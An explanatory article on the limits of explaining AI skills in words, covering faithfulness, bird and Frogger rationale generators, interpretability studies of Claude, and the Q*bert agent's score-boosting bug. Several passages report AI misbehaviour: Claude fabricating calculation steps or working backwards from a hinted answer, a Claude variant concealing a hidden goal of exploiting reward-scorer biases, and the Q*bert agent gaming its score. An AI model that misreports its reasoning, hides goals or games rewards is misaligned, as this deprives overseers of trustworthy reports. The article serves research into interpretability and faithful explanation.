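# Limits of human language in explaining what AI systems have learned to do

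## What it means to explain an AI's skill in words

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today learn their skills from examples or from trial and error. Their builders write the training procedure but not the skill itself, so a system may play a game or sort photographs very well while nobody, even its builders, can say how it does so. Ordinary sentences seem to explain some of these skills. Researchers have built programs that supply an explanation in English when a system names the bird in a photograph. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) does something similar for a program that plays Frogger, a video game in which a frog must get past traffic. Other skills are reputedly hard to describe. The usual example is a program that found an unexpected way to score in the Atari game Q*bert, which MIT Technology Review covered in *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes,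 that's by cheating* (2018).

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Testing this claim first requires defining "explain", because a sentence can succeed as one kind of explanation and fail as another.

### Networks, activations and policies

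A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A network can have up to trillions of them, according to the glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026). The network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further step (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. A network that identifies birds, for example, might take in a photograph as a list of pixel values and output a list of scores, one per species. The lists that the layers compute along the way are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

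During training, a computer sets the network's weights automatically. It measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. Games rarely come with a list of correct moves, so developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, such as points, and the training procedure adjusts the system to increase that reward. The result is a policy, the rule by which the system picks its next action from what it observes. Mathematicians write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In most modern systems, a neural network stores the policy. It takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each available action.

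In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out the oddity that researchers can read every weight, compute every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. It is as if a biologist knew every reaction in every cell of an animal but could not say how the animal finds food. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. People know essentially all of a neural network's implementation, which is arithmetic, but they usually do not know its algorithm. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance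 between what models do and what people know about how they do it.

### Describing, giving the cause, and teaching

Someone who asks for an explanation of a skill may want a behavioural description, which covers what the system did, or a mechanistic explanation, which covers the internal steps that caused the output. They may also want to learn the skill and use it themselves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people also use explanations to assign blame or simply to persuade.

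An invented example shows how close together these can lie. A machine rates each fruit from 0 to 10 for redness and from 0 to 10 for size, and computes

score = 0.8 × redness − 0.3 × size.

The machine puts fruit with a positive score in the left tray and everything else in the right. A fruit with redness 9 and size 5 scores 7.2 − 1.5 = 5.7 and goes left. One with redness 2 and size 8 scores 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 and goes right. The behavioural description is that the machine put the smaller, redder fruit on the left. The causal explanation is only slightly longer: each point of redness added 0.8 to the score, each point of size subtracted 0.3, and the sign of the total decided the tray. To teach the skill, one can tell a new employee to send a fruit left whenever its redness is more than three-eighths of its size, since 0.3 divided by 0.8 is three-eighths.

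This works because there are only two numbers, each belongs to a property with an English name, and their contributions add up, so redness counts the same way for every fruit. A network that sorts fruit from photographs, however, has millions of parameters. Its inputs are pixels, none of which is "redness", and the activations in its middle layers need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Since each layer feeds the next, the effect of one number generally depends on many others, so there may be no true statement about the network like "redness counts for 0.8".

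The behavioural description, that small red fruit goes left, stays as short as before. The causal account grows with the network unless someone finds a pattern that summarises it. An explanation that teaches someone the skill differs from both. A complete list of the weights states the cause exactly, but no employee could use it to sort fruit. Yampolskiy similarly remarks that a network could be converted into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

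Even in the two-number case, the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose an engineer replaces the formula with a printed table that gives the right tray for each of the 121 combinations of whole-number ratings. On those ratings, the trays fill as before and the behavioural description stays the same, but the sentence about 0.8 and 0.3 is now false. If a fruit gets a rating of 7.5, the formula can handle it, but the table has no entry for it. Barez and colleagues warn that the same problem arises at full scale, where two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, one relying on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on shortcuts that do not.

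Games bring a further complication because an opponent, unlike a fruit being sorted, reacts. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) observes that what matters in a strategy depends on how the opponent responds, and that methods for describing fixed objects therefore do not carry over directly. Even a plain description of a policy for such a game needs many "if" and "unless" clauses.

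*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether words have taught anything, using pairs of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. One model labels a set of texts according to a written instruction, such as marking jokes that end with a surprise. A second model is given only the texts and the labels, and has to write an instruction that would have produced those labels. The researchers then apply the new instruction to texts they had held back and measure how closely its labels agree with those from the original. They chose not to rely on the wording of the two instructions, because the second model can produce words that sound like the rule without being able to apply it.

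Results varied across roughly 1,200 concepts. Models can already transmit some in full, such as "joke ends with surprise", but for "comic voice" the trend as models grew pointed to a plateau. Yet people agree with one another moderately or well on 76 per cent of the concepts that the models seemed unlikely ever to transmit. This agreement shows that people share a concept, but not that any of them could spell it out. Still, it counts against treating the models' failure as a fixed property of the concept, and Spangher and colleagues conclude that the limits depend on the model that carries out the instruction.

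### Plausible and faithful explanations

A causal explanation can convince people without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible.

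Suppose that the camera-based fruit sorter reacts to a supplier's blue sticker, and that so far only small red fruit have carried one. The explanation "It went left because it is small and red" is convincing and fits every case on record, but it is wrong about the cause. "It went left because of the sticker" is faithful, though it sounds implausible. The convincing explanation may even be correct about the task, since small red fruit may really belong on the left. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that good grounds for a conclusion are not a faithful explanation if the model reached it by another route.

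Programs that write explanations are especially prone to this problem. A text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce what people would write. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such training makes explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Ehsan and colleagues, for example, openly set out to explain the Frogger program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". A less obvious case is the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this text can present a valid path to the solution without matching the model's actual computation, and it can leave out factors that affected the answer.

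People's ratings of an explanation can't establish that it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually decides, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the supposedly decisive words in a text, but picks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation next to it for the real one.

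Researchers can better test an explanation by interfering with the system, for example by erasing the words the explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the output changes. In the fruit warehouse, this would mean peeling off the sticker. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations, layer by layer. The printed table would fail this test as an explanation of the fruit formula, even though it gets every tray right.

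An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so no summary will pass tests of faithfulness perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of declaring it present or absent. Yampolskiy's thesis uses a definition that requires an explanation to be "100% accurate", a standard that few explanations of human conduct would meet. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) gives the example of a child who says he ate his brother's dessert "because he stole a sausage from me first". This answer serves its purpose without any account of neurons. A machine decision may likewise have a good explanation even if it has no perfect one.

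### Four reasons why words might fail

Someone who says that an AI's skill cannot be put into words may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A skill may lack an explanation because nobody has traced its cause. A successful investigation would change that, and the cause might turn out to fit in a single sentence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) argues that attempts to work out the mechanisms inside networks have so far dealt with toy models or small fragments of larger ones, so untraced causes are normal. Finding out whether a skill's cause has been traced means checking who has looked inside the system and whether they intervened on it or only watched it play.

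Another possibility is that people do not perceive or cannot name the cue, the input feature that the machine's decision depends on, even though researchers may know what it is. Human skills show the same pattern. Yampolskiy remarks that most people cannot say how they recognise a face. Testing this possibility requires experiments on both people and the machine. An experimenter would change only the suspected cue, check that the machine's answer changes, and then find out whether people notice the change and what they call it.

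An accurate description may also be too long to use. Yampolskiy describes a network that decides on loans from a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names the top one or two is readable but omits the other 98 or so, which also contributed, while one that lists them all is of little use to anybody. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and holds that a theory of any large network would be "a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts", for future engineers as much as for present ones. Others disagree that it would be unstructured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that copes with new cases must have learned regularities, which make a shorter description possible. They admit that a short description may not be understandable (a compressed computer file is short but unreadable), and they offer only as a conjecture that humans can understand such networks. Sarkar expects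 explanations to lose more detail as models grow, but points out that physicists describe flowing water with equations that ignore its individual particles. A network's size therefore does not determine whether a usable description exists. To find out, researchers would need to measure how well the best description of a manageable length predicts what the system does.

Finally, no human concept may match what the system has learned. A concept here is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and that one learner can pass to another. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that people will need new words for those of machines. To support the claim that a concept has no human match, researchers would have to isolate it inside the system, show that existing words, even in combination,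 fail to pick it out, and then try to teach it to people. If people can learn it, as chess grandmasters have reportedly done with some machine concepts, a new word can stand for it and the gap was in vocabulary. If they can't, that is some evidence of a deeper limit, but only for the learners and teaching methods tested.

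## Why bird identification and Frogger could be explained in words

Programs have written readable English explanations for both bird identification and Frogger. But those programs learned their sentences from people, and nothing in their training rewarded them for reporting why the bird classifier or the game-playing program had acted as it did. The two tasks may therefore not have avoided all four problems, even though the explanations are readable.

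### Writing sentences about birds

The bird project started from a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species. *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016) describes how crowd workers wrote ten sentences for each photograph. The instructions told them to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words and to leave out the species name, the background and what the bird was doing. Workers were not asked how to tell one species from another. A diagram labelled the parts of a bird for those who didn't know the terms.

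Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, used these sentences to train a program that explains a classifier's answers. The classifier is a neural network that names the species correctly 84 per cent of the time. Just before its final step, it reduces the photograph to a list of 8,192 activations. A second network receives this list and the name of the chosen species, and writes a sentence one word at a time. At each step it takes in the previous word and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program draws the next word according to these probabilities, and stops when it draws a marker for the end of the sentence. The program also puts a standard opening containing the species name, such as "This is a western grebe because", in front of the network's sentence.

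Hendricks and colleagues wanted the sentences to fit the photograph and to mention what sets the species apart. To make them fit, they trained the writing network to predict the human sentences word by word. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word the person used. If a worker wrote "red" and the network had given it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it rises to 2.30. As training reduces the penalty, the network's sentences come to resemble what people write about such pictures.

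People often write things like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which is true of many species. The researchers therefore added a reward for sentences that give the species away. They trained a third network to guess the species from a sentence alone, without the photograph. Whenever the writing network produces a sentence during training, the reward is the probability that this third network assigns to the correct species. Training then reduces the quantity

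penalty − λ × expected reward,

where the number λ sets how much the reward counts. The reward applies to the sentence as a whole because a combination of features can be distinctive when its parts are not. Plenty of birds are black and others have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye points to the bronzed cowbird. Since drawing a word is an all-or-nothing step, the usual method of following the slope of the error does not work here. Hendricks and colleagues borrowed a technique from reinforcement learning that makes each sampled sentence more probable in proportion to its reward.

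The third network named the right species for only 22 per cent of the sentences written by people in a held-back set, though guessing would succeed once in 200 tries. A comparison of five versions of the program showed that this accuracy was still enough to improve the writing.

| Version | Similarity to human sentences about the same photograph (higher is better) | Average place of the right species among 200 (lower is better) | Average rank from bird watchers (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
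|---|---|---|---|
| Species name only | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Photograph only | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Both, without the reward | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward, without the species name | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full program | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

For the middle column, the researchers compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked by similarity. The full program did best on every measure, but its lead with the bird watchers was small. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs from best to worst, so a version they found no better or worse than the others would average 3. The full program averaged 2.78. The runner-up averaged 2.92, although it never received the photograph and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. Much of what the bird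 watchers valued seems to have been field-guide knowledge, which a program can supply without information about how the classifier reached its answer.

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the writing network the wrong species name on purpose. When they labelled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the sentences included colours that the birds in the photographs did not have. The photograph still had some influence, since the colours named for the oriole were close to its real yellow-orange. A classifier with 84 per cent accuracy passes on a wrong name about one time in six, and the program then writes a "because" sentence for that name.

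### Features that were not in the picture

The program could describe a bird incorrectly even when it had the right species name. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a feature is common in a species, a network may learn to mention it whether or not it appears in the photograph. In the earlier study, the version that received only the species name described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one that had none.

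Their repair checks the writing network's output without changing the network. The network first produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph. A simple procedure cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". Another model, trained on a separate set of labelled photographs, then finds the region of the picture that best fits each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare, since a belly has vaguer edges than an eye and may score lower even when the phrase is right. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained another network, the "phrase-critic", to combine the phrases, regions and scores into one number for the whole sentence.

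To train the critic, they needed sentences that were slightly wrong. They took human descriptions and swapped details, so that a "yellow belly" became a "yellow beak" or a "red head" became a "black head", and made ten such false sentences for each photograph. For each pair of a true and a false sentence, the critic's penalty is

max(0, score of false sentence − score of true sentence + 1),

which reaches zero only when the true sentence wins by at least one point. In use, the program throws out clumsy candidates and keeps the remaining sentence with the highest score.

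Crowd workers then checked the results for 2,000 photographs, judging each phrase by a majority vote of three. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct was 52.10 per cent without the critic and 61.97 per cent with it. (The running text of the paper gives slightly lower figures, 51.49 and 59.67.) The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.64 to 77.96 per cent, so the remaining mistakes must have been in fewer sentences. In one of the roughly four in ten sentences that still contained an error, the program gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit. Researchers are still working on the general problem, and *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) is a benchmark for image descriptions whose claims the picture does not support.

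The critic checks each sentence only against the photograph, so a sentence can pass and still be wrong about why the classifier chose that species. For example, a western grebe's red eye distinguishes it from a Laysan albatross, but the classifier may have relied on the shape of the neck or the water around the bird. Finding out would require recolouring the eye in the photograph and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes, which neither bird study did. The writing network does receive the classifier's activations, but it is trained only to turn them into a fitting and distinctive sentence, and nothing in that training rewards it for identifying which activations determined the species.

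The same holds for the later program's statements about what a bird is not. Given a photograph of a crested auklet, for example, it generates the explanation that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill. The critic picked this feature because, of the features typical of cormorants, it fits the photograph worst. The explanation therefore does not show what would have changed the classifier's answer, although it sounds as if it does.

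Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "justification", which relates the answer to visible evidence, from "introspection", which reports how the network arrived at it. Their example of introspection begins "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". They chose justification because people who know nothing about computer vision can use it.

### Frogger players thinking aloud

In Frogger, the frog must cross traffic and floating logs. An explanation of a move has to cover what may happen next as well as describe the scene. No ready-made collection of explained moves existed to learn from, so Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people who talked through their thinking while they played. The players matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason.

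For this first version, the researchers turned the players' remarks into a grammar, a set of rules for generating similar sentences and choosing which kind suits each situation. The choice depends on the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards. The researchers wrote this information as a string of symbols, which let them treat explanation as translation. They used an encoder-decoder network, then a common tool for translating between human languages. The encoder condenses the string into a list of numbers, which the decoder turns into an English sentence.

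The researchers tested the network on situations held out of training, using three maps with different amounts of traffic and logs. Its sentences matched the right rule in 77.7, 68.7 and 80.0 per cent of cases. A program that always used the most common rule would have scored between 16.8 and 20.4 per cent. These scores measure how well the network had learned a grammar that the researchers built from people's remarks, so even a perfect score would not have shown why the game-playing program acted as it did.

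Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, did not use the grammar. They built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move and turned on the player's microphone so the player could explain the move. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct it right away or in a replay after the game. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The network received symbols for the objects on the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, and it produced a rationale, the sort of reason a human player would give. One rationale for a move to the right was that the frog had to avoid cars to the left and in front.

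The researchers trained two kinds of generator. The "focused-view" generator received only a seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog and tended to produce short reasons about the next step. The "complete-view" generator received the whole board and produced longer reasons, often about what might happen later. For the same move to the right, its reason was that a more central position would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

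### What people thought of the rationales

Three user studies tested whether people liked such sentences. In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined being confined to a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed its numerical ratings of how useful each option was. Most people were happiest with the robot that gave rationales and least happy with the one that displayed numbers, and all the differences between the robots were statistically significant.

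In one of two further studies in the 2019 paper, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from a generator, one that the researchers had picked as the best human explanation of the move, and one drawn at random from the human explanations. They rated each rationale on a five-point scale for whether it gave them confidence in the frog's ability, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four questions, by an estimated 1.90 points, but lower than the best human ones. Random explanations are a weak baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that outscoring them mainly shows that the generated rationales are not nonsense.

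In the other study, 65 people compared the two generators directly. They favored the complete-view rationales by 48 to 15 on confidence, by 46 to 17 for explaining a robot's mistake, and by 45 to 18 for explaining a surprising move. People liked the detail and apparent planning. One said that knowing the plan in advance "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier".

### Why a Frogger rationale does not reveal the policy

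In the 2019 studies, the researchers fed the generators moves made by human players, not by a trained program. A rationale could therefore receive high ratings for explaining "the agent" even though no learned policy had chosen the move.

This was possible because of what the generator takes as input. If s is the situation on the board and a is the move, the generator computes

rationale = g(s, a),

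and the policy π(a | s), the rule that picked the move, appears nowhere in it. Suppose one program moves the frog right because it has calculated that a car is coming, while another moves right on every third turn regardless of the traffic. If both move right in the same situation, the generator treats them alike, and both may get a sentence about avoiding cars. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, present this independence as an advantage, because a game developer can add rationales to a character without changing or even knowing how it makes decisions.

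The Frogger researchers also had a program that learned the game by itself, through a method called Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every combination of situation and move, and takes the move with the highest estimate. The 2017 paper's example of a literal explanation is that the move had the highest value in this situation. Most people would learn little from that, and it doesn't explain how the value came to be the highest. It does describe the cause of the choice, but the robot that displayed such numbers was the one people liked least.

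The researchers found that this learning program could play well when it received only a limited window of the board. If someone attached the complete-view generator to it, a rationale might cite a log far outside that window, which the program could not have taken into account. Yet people preferred complete-view rationales, partly because these seemed to account for the whole scene.

Both projects worked because people already had words for what mattered in the task, and researchers could collect many descriptions that used them. Crowd workers can recognize and name a red eye, and Frogger players know what cars and logs are. The Frogger network received the board as symbols for such objects, so it did not have to find them in raw pixels. But the programs can only recombine what people have said. The Frogger generator's output vocabulary contained 1,104 items, according to the paper on game-playing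 agents. If a policy depended on a pattern of movement that no player had mentioned, the generator would have no training sentences about it but would still produce a fluent explanation about cars. A readable explanation therefore shows that people can describe how they would do the task themselves, but it is weak evidence that the program's skill is easy to describe.

### A language model explains its own addition

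In a large language model, unlike these systems, the same network does the task and writes the explanation, so the explanation might better reflect what caused the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) tested this on simple sums by examining the activations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model while it worked out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps.

When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method that children learn at school. In this method, one adds the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carried 1 (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

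Anthropic's researchers found two calculations running side by side inside the model. One estimates roughly how large the sum is, while the other works out its last digit exactly. Suppose the rough calculation places the sum between 88 and 97. The exact one uses the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95. This procedure never needs to carry a 1 into the tens column.

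The researchers also intervened on the last-digit calculation. In one text, the model had to predict a journal's year of publication, which it did by adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the pattern helps cause the answer, but no one has shown that the grebe's red eye helps cause the bird's identification.

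The model's explanations of arithmetic don't match how it calculates, even though the same network does both. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. The Frogger generator also imitated human explanations.

Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short inputs, and that its tools may introduce features that are not in the model. Other models may also add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that GPT-J, an older language model, represents each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and adds in a way that resembles turning a clock dial. In a simplified version with 100 marks on the dial, each mark is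 3.6 degrees from the next, so the number 36 is at 129.6 degrees. Adding 59 turns the dial another 212.4 degrees, to 342 degrees, which is the position of 95.

None of these procedures is particularly hard to describe in English. People did not know them because nobody had looked for them, which is the first of the four reasons words might fail. The model's own account, though fluent, could not replace that search.

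### When models' explanations match their computation

Claude's explanation in the addition example was made up, but Anthropic's other cases are mixed. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and the researchers found activations representing the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. The written reasoning was faithful as far as they could trace it. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the user gave a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A reader who saw only the text could easily have taken the invented steps for real ones.

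Explanations can also leave out the important part. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automatic systems that score models during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when they asked directly, but its activations contained signs of it.

Researchers can sometimes produce a short explanation in words that is also well supported by tests. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude appears to work out "Texas" first and then use it to reach "Austin". Anthropic's researchers tested this causal explanation, which could have proved wrong, by replacing the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected if Claude uses the state to find the capital. The researchers got the explanation by studying Claude's activations, not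 by asking Claude.

More recently, researchers have studied whether models have any direct access to such internal states. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes how researchers isolate the pattern for a concept such as "betrayal" by comparing the model's activations for two very similar sentences. They wanted to know whether a model that notices its own odd output can also detect the unusual internal activity behind it. As the article's title indicates, they concluded that Claude can, and Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) also reports signs of the ability. These results do not contradict the one on addition, because noticing that a concept is active is easier than listing the steps of a calculation.

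In 2026, Anthropic presented evidence that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that play a special role in its processing. The company likens them to the brain activity that people are aware of, can describe and can use for deliberate reasoning. If the steps of mental addition lie outside this set, that would help explain why the model's account of them is wrong. The reliability of a self-explanation would then depend on which part of the computation it describes, so an accurate explanation of one task would not guarantee an accurate explanation of another.

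### Are plausible rationales worth having?

Ehsan and colleagues defend plausible rationales by pointing to how people explain themselves. People often aren't conscious of what causes their behaviour and come up with a reason when pressed. Others still accept such reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind, and conversation works well enough. A person on a search-and-rescue mission with a robot can't study tables of numbers and may need an answer at once. A rationale provides one quickly and in familiar terms, with some loss of accuracy, and the researchers say that deeper technical explanations may have to supplement it. By 2019, they had replaced their original word "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older word suggests making excuses.

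Rationales can also be useful without revealing the policy. If the sentence about a car on the left is true, it points out a real danger on the board. A beginner could learn something about Frogger from it, much as a reader of the bird sentences could learn what a western grebe looks like. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), looking back on the project, describes the goal of its first stage as showing that a program could generate satisfactory rationales, and the project met that goal.

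The objection is that users take away more than this. One participant in the 2017 study said the rationales let people "get into" the robot's mind. In 2019, another preferred the detailed rationales because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning to hopefully avoid future mistakes". But the reasoning in the rationales came from the human players whose remarks trained the generator, so someone who used it to repair the robot might adjust the wrong thing. The person who hoped to catch mistakes early by knowing the plan would have the same trouble, because the generator produced the plan and the robot might not have had one.

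The 2017 robots show how much people's satisfaction with a system can differ from its quality. All three moved identically and were equally competent, so the robot with the rationales got higher ratings only because of how it spoke. That does no harm if the purpose is to make a computer game more enjoyable, one of the uses the researchers had in mind, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on a robot for food.

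Much of the dispute depends on a claim that both sides could test. According to the paper on game-playing agents, rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process of an agent" but still provide insight into why it made a decision. Both can be true when a program happens to rely on the same things as a human player. If it avoids cars because they are dangerous to it, a human reason for avoiding cars will be roughly right. The match is least certain when the program fails or does something unexpected, because it may then be responding to something a person would ignore. The researchers expect people to want explanations most in those same situations.

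An experimenter could check the match by removing the car that a rationale mentions and seeing whether the program still moves the frog to the right. The Frogger studies did not include this test. The 2017 paper instead proposed adding more and more errors to the rationales to see when people lose confidence. That would show how well people notice false statements about the board, but they could not notice a false reason if its description of the board was accurate.

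## What the Q*bert agent did and what remains unexplained

The Frogger researchers had a reason in English for every move, but nothing linked those reasons to a policy. The Q*bert agent had a policy but no accompanying explanation, and it played in a way its makers hadn't expected. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* called its moves "inexplicable". Whether that word is fair depends on whether it refers to what the program did, why the game rewarded it, or what on the screen prompted its moves.

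### The game and its scoring

The agent, a program that acts in a game, played the version of Q*bert that Parker Brothers sold in 1983 for the Atari 2600, a home console. The player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes, and landing on a cube changes its colour. Once every cube has the target colour, the round ends, the player collects a bonus and a new pyramid appears. The player loses one of four lives by touching a red or purple ball, touching Coily, a snake that chases the character, or jumping off the pyramid. Coily will follow the character over the edge, however, so players can get rid of it by leaping onto a floating disc at the last moment.

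Players earn 25 points for each cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for finishing a round, according to Arcade History's *Q*bert [Model PB5360]*. The pyramid has six rows with 21 cubes in total, so a first round without other bonuses earns 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points. At that rate, a player would have to finish about 276 rounds to reach a million.

### How the agent learned

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) wanted to know whether a simple training method from the 1970s, called an evolution strategy, could compete with newer methods on eight Atari games, and were not looking for bugs.

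The Q*bert agent's policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. Its input was the current screen, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and three earlier screens taken at intervals of four frames. The network computed one number for each possible joystick action, and the program carried out the action with the highest number. Nobody gave the network a list of objects or the rules of the game.

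Training began with random parameters, written θ. In each round of training, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added small random changes to the parameters of each copy and let every copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by score, kept the random changes of the best 50 and combined them:

new θ = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

Here ε₁ stands for the random changes in the best copy, ε₂ for those in the second best, and so on, while σ sets the size of the changes. The weights w are proportional to log(50.5) − log(rank) and add up to 1. The best copy gets about 8.2 per cent of the total weight, the second 6.8 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent. Since the formula uses ranks and not scores, the best copy has the same influence whether it leads by ten points or a million.

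The network learned from the game score alone. Each game could last up to 25,000 steps and continued after the character lost a life, so that training could favour strategies that span several lives. The researchers trained the network three times from different starting points, each time on 400 processors for ten hours.

The researchers also suggested how the agent found the bug during training, in remarks to The Register quoted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert*. The agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. Then, they suspect, one of the mutated copies hit the bug and scored far more than the others, which gave it the largest weight in the average. The next network moved a little towards that copy, more of its own copies hit the bug, and the cycle repeated. This explains what caused the skill to arise without requiring any knowledge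 of what the network computes. It is only a conjecture, because the researchers did not report going back through the training records to find that copy.

They added that common reinforcement learning methods might have missed the bug. Those methods tend to learn strategies that bring some reward quickly, whereas the bug may appear only after the agent has wasted time or even lost a life.

### Two strange ways to score

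In the first version of their paper, from February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues described two unusual solutions. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies. They wrote that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle.

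This description was easy to understand, and news reports repeated it, but part of it was wrong. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter corrected it later that year in the conference version of *Back to Basics*. The agent does not lose a life when it jumps. The jump triggers a bug, already known to players, that makes the game ignore the character's death. The agent's behaviour had not changed between the two versions of the paper. The researchers had watched a character die and carry on, and had supplied a reason that made sense under the normal rules. Even a description of behaviour can include a guess about causes, in this case about the game rather than the network.

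The other solution made the case famous. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from cube to cube in what the February version describes as a seemingly random manner. The cubes start to blink when the next round would normally begin, and the score climbs to nearly a million by the time limit. The researchers wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

### How often it worked

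The agent did not do this reliably. The researchers tested each finished network in 30 games, which differed only in a short random wait at the start. The network that had found the blinking pyramid scored low in 22 of them. Alphr's statement that the agent exploited the bug every time it played is therefore wrong.

| Training run | Average score over 30 games | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
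| Second | 16,673.3 | 6.2 |
| Third | 5,136.7 | 4,093.9 |

The best run's average of 263,242 points over 30 games describes none of those games well. The games total 7,897,260 points, so if the 22 low games scored about 10,000 each, the other eight must have averaged about 960,000. The assumption about the low games hardly matters, because the eight would have averaged about 987,000 even if the low games had scored nothing. These estimates also fit the reported spread, since eight scores of 960,000 and 22 of 10,000 have a standard deviation of about 427,000.

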